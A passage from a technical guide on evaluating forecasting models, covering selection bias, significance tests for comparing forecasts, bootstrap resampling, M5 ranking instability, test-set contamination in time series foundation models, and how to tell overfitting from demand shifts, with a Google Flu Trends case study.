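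This works only if the forecaster uses the final test once. If a disappointing result leads the forecaster to change the model and test again, the last 13 weeks become part of the data used to choose the model. The risk of a misleading score grows when each new model builds on the scores of earlier ones. Mania and colleagues explain that with k models and n test observations, the error from choosing among models fixed in advance grows like √(log k/n), but deliberately combining models according to their scores can produce a bias that grows like √(k/n). For 100 models, the second quantity is nearly five times the first, ignoring constants. The M5 competition limited this problem by giving entrants repeated feedback on one 28-day period and ranking them on the next, with no scores for that second period until the end.

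Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed how overfitting can occur during model selection. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 observations each and repeatedly adjusted a classifier's settings to lower its cross-validation error. On average, that error kept falling, but the true error stopped improving after 30 to 40 adjustments and then rose. On standard benchmarks, the effects of this overfitting were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. If one algorithm is tuned more heavily than another, a comparison between them can therefore favor the wrong one.

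Cawley and Talbot recommend treating model selection as part of fitting and repeating it for every new training set. Their method, nested cross-validation, uses an inner test to choose the model and an outer test to measure the accuracy of the whole procedure. Their data were not time series, but a rolling-origin test can follow the same rule. At each origin, the forecaster chooses a model using only earlier data, then forecasts the next eight weeks. The average error measures how accurate the company's forecasts would have been if it had chosen models this way. If the choice changes at almost every origin, the data do not clearly favour any of the models.

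A short record may not have enough data for both tests. In that case, comparing two or three models chosen in advance is safer than tuning 20 and reporting the best score.

### The uncertainty of a difference

To compare two models, the forecaster should subtract their errors for the same user and period, then study the differences. If each score has a standard error of 3% and the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard error of only 1.3%. Treating the scores as independent would give 4.2%. A 3% improvement is therefore fairly strong evidence in a paired comparison but looks like noise if the forecaster ignores the pairing.

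The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, does this for two sets of forecasts of one series. Let d be the difference between the two models' losses in each period, such as their squared errors. For forecasts made h periods ahead, the test statistic is

DM = average of d ÷ √{[c₀ + 2(c₁ + … + cₕ₋₁)]/n},

where n is the number of forecasts, c₀ is the variance of d and cₖ is its covariance with its own value k periods earlier. The covariances are needed because forecasts made several periods ahead overlap. A shock in May affects the May, June and July forecasts if all three were made before it happened. With many forecasts, a statistic beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

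With few forecasts, the test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published a correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n]/n}

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 12 monthly forecasts made three months ahead, the factor is 0.79 and the threshold rises to 2.20. The original statistic must therefore reach 2.78 instead of 1.96.

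No correction can make up for having almost no data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory had planned to use the test on real series but dropped it because, with three forecast origins per series, it had too little power to detect a difference. The test also does not account for how the forecaster chose the models. If one of them was picked as the best of 20 on the same data, part of its measured advantage comes from luck in the selection.

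Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) point out in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* that the Diebold–Mariano test compares errors over time within one series. A comparison across many users needs a different test, so they ranked the models on each series and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size, so one extreme value has little influence. In their electricity data, one almost constant series out of 47 raised the average MASE of two neural networks to about a million. Removing that series did not change the conclusions based on ranks.

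### Resampling users instead of rows

When the errors come from many users, the forecaster can estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The most important choice is whether to draw individual rows, each covering one user in one week, or whole users.

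Suppose a company tests a new model on ten users for 20 weeks, which gives 200 rows. For one heavy user, the new model's absolute error is lower than the old model's by an average of 20 units a week, with a standard deviation of 10. For each of the other nine, the new model's error is higher by an average of 0.2 units, with a standard deviation of 1. The average improvement is (20 − 9 × 0.2)/10 = 1.82 units per row.

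| What each draw picks | Standard error | 95% interval for the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One row | 0.49 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| One user, with all 20 weeks | 1.92 | −0.2 to 5.9 |

The new model is clearly better when we resample rows, with an improvement of 3.7 standard errors, but not when we resample users. The heavy user is missing from 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the user samples, and the old model is better in all of those. The heavy user's 20 rows are reliable evidence that the new model suits that account, but not that it suits other users.

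How to resample depends on how the company will use the model. If it will use the new model only for these ten users and expects the heavy one to stay, the new model is probably better for total demand. The main uncertainty is whether that advantage will continue in later weeks, so the company should resample blocks of successive weeks, keeping all users together. If it plans to use the model for other customers, it should resample users. With only one or two heavy users, even the resulting interval is unreliable, and the company should report the heavy users' results separately.

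Local events can also affect many users at once, in which case a company could resample whole cities as well as individual users. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) did this with rain gauges, comparing a foundation model's errors on gauges inside and outside its training data. When gauges were resampled one at a time, the largest training advantage consistent with the data was 4.8% to 5.2%, depending on the size of the model. Resampling whole areas, because nearby gauges record the same storms, raised that limit to between 5.2% and 5.7%.

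### Testing M5's leading approach again

Even a test with thousands of products can give an unstable ranking if it covers only one period. The M5 competition ranked its entries on only 28 days of sales. *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition* (Ma and Fildes, 2021) checks whether the leading approach, adding up product-level forecasts from pooled models, would have done as well in other months.

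They used five successive 28-day test periods, the last of which decided the competition. They trained two LightGBM models on all 30,490 product-store series, using inputs taken from the winning entry. One was recursive, using each day's forecast as an input for the next day's. The other forecast all 28 days directly. A third LightGBM model forecast 70 store-department totals and divided them among products according to recent sales. They also ran the winner's combination of six models.

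The table gives the competition's overall error, the weighted RMSSE averaged over all twelve levels.

| Model | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 (final ranking) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product level, recursive | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Product level, direct | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| Store-department level | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.509 | 0.576 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
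| Winner's combination | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.634 | 0.518 | 0.584 |

The direct and recursive product-level models were almost equally accurate on average, but their ranking changed between periods. The recursive model's error was 27% lower in one period, and the direct model's was 23% lower in the next, which decided the competition. The changes were even larger for the company total, where the recursive model's error rose from 0.213, the lowest of the five methods tested, to 0.537, the highest.

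Ma and Fildes conclude that this inconsistency made the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery". The team that finished fourth used a similar direct model and had not expected to do well, because its error had been higher in three of the four earlier periods. Ma and Fildes trace the instability to errors that many products share. These errors add up in the totals, and their correlation changes from month to month, but the models' training does not account for this correlation.

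Luck affected the models' ranking mainly on the totals. For single products in single stores, the recursive model was the most accurate of the three LightGBM models in all five periods, with errors between 0.814 and 0.867. In every period, both product-level models also beat regressions fitted to each series. The evidence that pooling helps at the product level is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular model is best.

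Ma and Fildes recommend that future competitions use several rolling test sets. Even five periods may be too few to settle a close comparison. The store-department model beat the winner's combination in four of the five, but its average advantage of 0.020 was smaller than the standard error of 0.023. All five periods also fell in the first half of one year, so they don't show how either model performs at Christmas.

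### Benchmarks that a model has already seen

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced 401 datasets through the training and testing of 22 published models to measure how often foundation models have trained on public test data. Only 6% of the datasets, or about 24, were absent from every model's training data. Comparing dataset names can miss overlap, since one set of electricity records appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in another.

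Test error can also be unfairly low when the training data include related series that cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment with public transport in Madrid in which the researchers kept all metro data out of training. The average error was 439 when the bus, road and train data ended before the metro test began, but 248 when they continued through the test period. Meyer and colleagues ran a similar test themselves, withholding the S&P 500 share index and training a small network on 484 other series. Extending the data for seven other share indices through the 2020 crash lowered the network's error during the crash by about 12%.

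These experiments used small models trained for the purpose, so they do not show how much contamination helps a released foundation model. Yang and colleagues measured this for Chronos on daily rainfall. They confirmed value by value that 299 stretches of rainfall data were in its training files, then compared its forecasts for those stretches with its forecasts for 300 stretches from similar gauges that were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the data it had trained on, but so did five models that had apparently trained on neither group, so the gauges in the training files were probably harder to forecast. The study could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5% or more.

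The effect may have been small because Chronos saw each day of these records only about once in training, by Yang and colleagues' estimate. In a separate experiment, they continued training several models on data with planted copies. One Chronos model needed about 20 exposures before it forecast the copied series noticeably better, and a TimesFM model needed about 10. TimesFM also improved on series when it had trained only on near-copies of them. The small effect for Chronos on rainfall is therefore weak evidence about other models and other data.

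### Cleaner tests for foundation models

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried the simplest remedy, which is to test models on data recorded after their release. They compared 13 methods on seven groups of series from January 2026 onwards. Foundation models were the most accurate on five groups, the Theta method ranked first on electricity, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from a seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM-3 does not meet the study's own condition, because Google released it on August 31, 2026, according to Ebrahim and El-Kotory. Its documented Wikipedia data end in 2023, so it probably had not seen those test series, but its release date does not guarantee that.

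A model tested on new dates may also have already trained on the same kind of data. The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where TimesFM-3's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that Wikipedia page views made up most of the data used to train TimesFM. But TimesFM-3's error was only 11% lower than that of a neural network trained solely on the study's own Wikipedia series, so much of the gain was available without a foundation model. A retailer should not expect the same improvement on spare parts.

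Simulated data avoid the problem of copies, because the series do not exist until the researcher generates them. However, as Ebrahim and El-Kotory acknowledge, TimesFM-3 was trained partly on synthetic series, so its training data may include series generated by similar processes. Simulations also leave out many complications of real demand.

The strongest protection is to record forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that does this for energy data. In each round, it gives participants the latest observations, accepts forecasts only until the next value is due, and scores them once the actual values arrive. Another live benchmark, *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), scores a model only on tasks issued after the model joined.

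Recording forecasts in advance prevents leaks, but uncertainty still has to be measured. TS-Arena calculates intervals for its ratings by replaying the same rounds in random order 500 times. These intervals show only how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds. Drawing rounds with replacement would better show how much the rating might change with new ones.

A test on data recorded after a model's release is weaker than a live test if someone makes the forecasts after the outcomes are known. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) keeps the two kinds of test separate and uses a scheduled job to issue forecasts while most of the hours they cover are still in the future. A company can do the same by saving each forecast with its date, the model version and the data available at the time. The main drawback is the wait, since testing a yearly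 cycle once takes a year.

### What an accuracy claim must state

1. The forecast origins and horizon, and the number of users, orders and complete cycles in the test.
2. How many models and settings the forecaster tried, including those discarded, and which data decided the choice.
3. The error measure, how it weights users, and separate results for heavy and light users.
4. The errors of simple baselines on the same data.
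5. The difference from the best baseline, with an interval and a statement of whether it comes from resampling rows, users or periods.
6. The result for each test period as well as the average.
7. For a foundation model, its release date, what is known about its training data, and whether the forecasts were recorded before the outcomes.

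## Telling overfitting from a real change in demand

A forecast can do worse in use than in testing because the model fitted noise or because demand has since changed. An overfitted model needs fewer parameters or more data, while a model that has missed a change needs to update faster, with more weight on recent data.

Either remedy can fail or do harm when applied to the other problem. The table gives expected squared errors, as multiples of the noise variance, for daily demand with no weekly pattern. In the last two columns, demand rose permanently four weeks ago by one standard deviation of the noise.

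| Training data | Weekday averages, no change | Weekday averages, recent rise | Flat average, recent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 13 weeks | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| 26 weeks | 1.04 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| 52 weeks | 1.02 | 1.87 | 1.85 |

Cutting the training data from 52 weeks to four raises the weekday model's error by 23% if demand has not changed, but lowers it by a third after the rise in demand. Switching to a flat average of all 52 weeks barely helps after the rise, because most of those weeks came before it.

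Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that a model needs adaptability rather than simplicity to cope with shifts in level. A long-run average and a naive forecast, which repeats the last value, are both simple, but only the naive forecast recovers one period after a shift. It also repeats the noise in that last value, so it beats the long-run average only if the shift is larger than about one standard deviation of the noise.

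### The signs of each cause

| Cause | When the error appears | Where it is worst | How a flat baseline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | At every past forecast origin | Users with few events | As well as the model or better throughout |
| Change in demand | After a particular date | Many users, under every model | Gets worse at the same date |
| Loss of a heavy user | After a particular date | One account and the totals that include it | Gets worse only there |
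| Leakage | When live use begins | Forecasts that relied on the leaked data | About as well as in the test |

Choosing the best of many models on the test data can also make accuracy drop at launch. In the earlier example of 20 models, this accounted for only about 6%, so a live error 40% above the test error would need another explanation.

*Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005) defines a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than in-sample performance. Its test averages the "surprise loss", which is the loss on each new forecast minus the average in-sample loss, and corrects for the part due to overfitting.

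Overfitting makes a model's mean squared error larger on new data than on the data used to fit it, by about 2ds²/n on average, where d is the number of fitted parameters, s² is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. For a model that fits seven weekday averages to daily data, this gap is 0.5 times the noise variance with four weeks of data but only 0.04 times with a year. A gap of 0.5 times the noise variance after a year of data would therefore point to a change in demand. That change could be in the average level of demand or in its noise, since noisier demand also widens the gap.

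### The checks in order

1. Rerun the model at earlier origins, using only the data available at each one, and plot the errors by date. An overfitted model will have had a large gap between in-sample and held-out error all along, while a change opens the gap at one date. A single average can hide this. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that professional and Federal Reserve forecasts of US inflation were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. If the model does well at every earlier origin but badly from its first live day, the forecaster should look for leakage by comparing the inputs it received in the test with those it receives in use.

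2. Compare the model with a flat baseline at the same origins. If both get worse at the same date, the level of demand has probably shifted or demand has become noisier. If only the cycle model gets worse, the cycle itself may have changed, since the flat forecast never used it. Repeating the comparison without the largest accounts shows whether one of them caused the problem.

3. Plot the error against the number of events and the amount of training data. Infrequent users have large percentage errors under any model, so the useful quantity is the model's error minus the flat baseline's. Under overfitting, this difference is largest for users with the fewest events and shrinks as the training data grow. If adding older data makes the forecasts worse, demand has probably changed.

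4. Refit the model with fewer terms. If the smaller model is more accurate at old and new origins alike, the larger one was overfitted. If it is more accurate only after a certain date, the removed terms probably described a pattern that has ended.

5. Test the forecast errors for a break. This check comes last because it is weakest when the change is recent.

### How a break test works

A structural break is a lasting change in a series at a particular date, such as a shift in its level. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection*, describe the widely used CUSUM test, which calculates for each date k

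C(k) = sum of the first k values − (k/n) × sum of all n values.

Without a shift, C(k) should stay near zero. The test divides the largest absolute value of C(k) by s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. In a long record of independent noise, this ratio exceeds 1.36 5% of the time. That threshold allows for the search over possible dates, as Fisher's threshold allows for the search for the largest peak.

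In a 52-week record, a shift in level halfway through must be about 0.75 standard deviations to reach the significance threshold on average. A shift four weeks before the end must be about 2.7 standard deviations. A forecaster who has just noticed a problem should therefore not take a non-significant result as evidence that demand is stable.

Slow drift can cause the opposite mistake. If each week's noise carries over half of the previous week's, the sums in the test vary about 1.7 times as much as with independent noise, so the usual threshold gives many false alarms. Grantham and colleagues give an example from climate data, where an apparent surge in global warming after 1974 would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable after accounting for autocorrelation.

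Rossi recommends checking forecast performance over time instead of testing a model's parameters for breaks, because a parameter break is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy to change. For example, a new weekday pattern does not affect a forecast of weekly totals.

### How shifts and cycles can be confused

Suppose a product sells 100 units a month for 18 months, then rises permanently to 110 in July of the second year. Averaging by calendar month gives 100 for January to June and 105 for July to December, which looks like a yearly cycle. A seasonal model will then forecast 100 units for the following January, when demand will be 110. Looking at each year separately exposes the mistake, because sales did not rise in July of the first year.

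Searching over periods can also produce a false cycle when demand has really changed. If the level of demand shifts halfway through a record, a single sine wave whose period equals the length of the record explains 81% of the variance the shift creates. This is another reason to require several complete cycles before accepting a period.

A seasonal cycle can also hide a real shift in demand. Suppose demand always rises by 20% in December, and a sixth of all customers leave at the end of November. December's demand then equals November's, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, and a monthly chart shows nothing unusual until January. Comparing December with the previous December shows the loss a month earlier. A break test should also use data with the seasonal pattern removed, and that pattern should be estimated from data before the suspected break. Otherwise, the estimate may absorb part of the shift.

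### Google Flu Trends and four winters of data

Google Flu Trends, an online service that ran from 2008 to 2015, used searches to estimate the current share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its figures. Its failures illustrate how hard it can be to tell overfitting from real change, although it did not forecast demand.

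Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) built the flu model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* by testing 50 million common search queries one at a time in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They had 128 weekly CDC figures for each region, or 1,152 in all. They ranked the queries by how well each one matched the CDC figures for weeks left out of its fit, then found that the sum of the top 45 matched best.

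The 1,152 figures are not fully independent, because all nine regions went through the same four winters. A query that rises every winter can match flu in every region. "High school basketball" ranked among the top 100 queries, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st. The cut-off excluded both, and all 45 chosen queries were related to flu, while 19 of the next 55 were not.

Many of the chosen queries were still only loosely tied to flu. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, reported that only 14% of them contained the word "flu". Queries about complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the search volume.

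Castle argues that strict significance levels can control overfitting even in a very large search. With 10,000 irrelevant variables and a threshold of 0.0001, an average of one is kept. The same standard would require a threshold of one in 50 million for Google's queries. Even that threshold would not remove a query that rises every winter, because its match with flu in the training data is not due to chance.

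The held-out test could not reveal this weakness because the 42 later weeks that Ginsberg and colleagues had kept back covered little more than one ordinary flu season, in which flu again coincided with winter. Over those weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures, and Cook and colleagues write that this result suggested the model was not overfitted.

### The missed outbreak and the later overestimates

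In spring 2009, the H1N1 virus, or swine flu, began to spread outside the usual winter flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with official data on how far visits for flu-like illness rose above the normal seasonal level. The model's estimate of this excess was only 3% of the official figure.

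Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, more of them directly about flu. The new model later overestimated flu instead. For the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the excess was 2.68 times the official figure, and its estimated peak was 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with 6.1% in the CDC data. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

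Olson and colleagues found that the first model explained 91% of the variation in the official figures during the fitting period, but 64% afterwards. For the second model, the share fell from 94% to 73%. These figures understate the problem because correlation doesn't measure errors in level. During the first wave of the 2009 outbreak, the first model explained 91% of the variation even though it missed almost the entire rise. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29, using a slightly different period and leaving out two weeks of intense media attention.

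### Overfitting or changed searches

Critics associate overfitting mainly with the first model. Olson and colleagues describe early concerns that mining so many queries might overfit the historical data, and note that the 2009 outbreak differed in timing from those used to fit the model. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, also note that the model was trained on years when flu was high in winter and low in summer.

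Cook and colleagues give more weight to changes in search behaviour. During the 2009 outbreak, people searched less for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia than expected from the earlier relationship between searches and flu. People with flu may also use different search terms in summer.

Most explanations for the later overestimates involve a change in searches. Google's engineers blamed media coverage that led worried people to search for flu, and Olson and colleagues also considered this possible. Lazer and colleagues doubt media coverage was the main cause, because the estimate was already 65% too high in the first week of 2012, well before the heavy coverage. They suggest Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible. They also criticise the engineers for choosing not to use earlier CDC reports, which would have helped to correct the estimates whatever the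 cause.

Google did not publish the full list of queries, so outsiders could not test these explanations by refitting the model with fewer terms. Still, its estimates were too high for two years, which suggests a change in the relationship between searches and flu more than it suggests fitted noise, because noise would usually produce errors in both directions. The 2009 failure fits both explanations, since a model that had partly learned to detect winter would fail when flu arrived in another season.

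### What a simple lagged baseline achieved

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a naive forecast that repeats the previous week's CDC figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the naive forecast had an average absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. This comparison used revised CDC figures, which were not available at the time. For the weeks that had first-release figures, the errors against those figures were 0.27 for the naive forecast and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

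The naive forecast's error was almost the same after the 2009 update, at 0.19, so flu had not become harder to predict. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier, had an error of 0.73, much worse than either method. It did badly because the size and timing of flu's yearly cycle vary a lot from year to year.

The naive forecast was available only on the Friday of the week it described. Lazer and colleagues set a harder test by using CDC figures that were at least two weeks old. Google revised the model again in 2013, partly to dampen spikes in searches caused by media coverage, and they studied the 30 weeks after that revision.

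| Method, 2013–14 season | Average absolute error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.211 |
| Earlier CDC figures and week of the year | 0.233 |
| Both, plus Google's recent errors | 0.085 |

The first two methods did not differ significantly. The combined model's advantage was significant across the regions but not in the national data.

The search data were therefore useful once recent CDC figures corrected them. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reached a similar conclusion with a constantly refitted model. There, adding Google's estimates to past flu levels lowered the error on new data by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), written partly by Google's flu team, also added past flu levels to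 a search-based model.

A demand forecaster can make the same correction by adding recent demand and the model's recent errors as inputs. For infrequent users, those errors should come from a group of similar users, because one person's recent errors are mostly noise.
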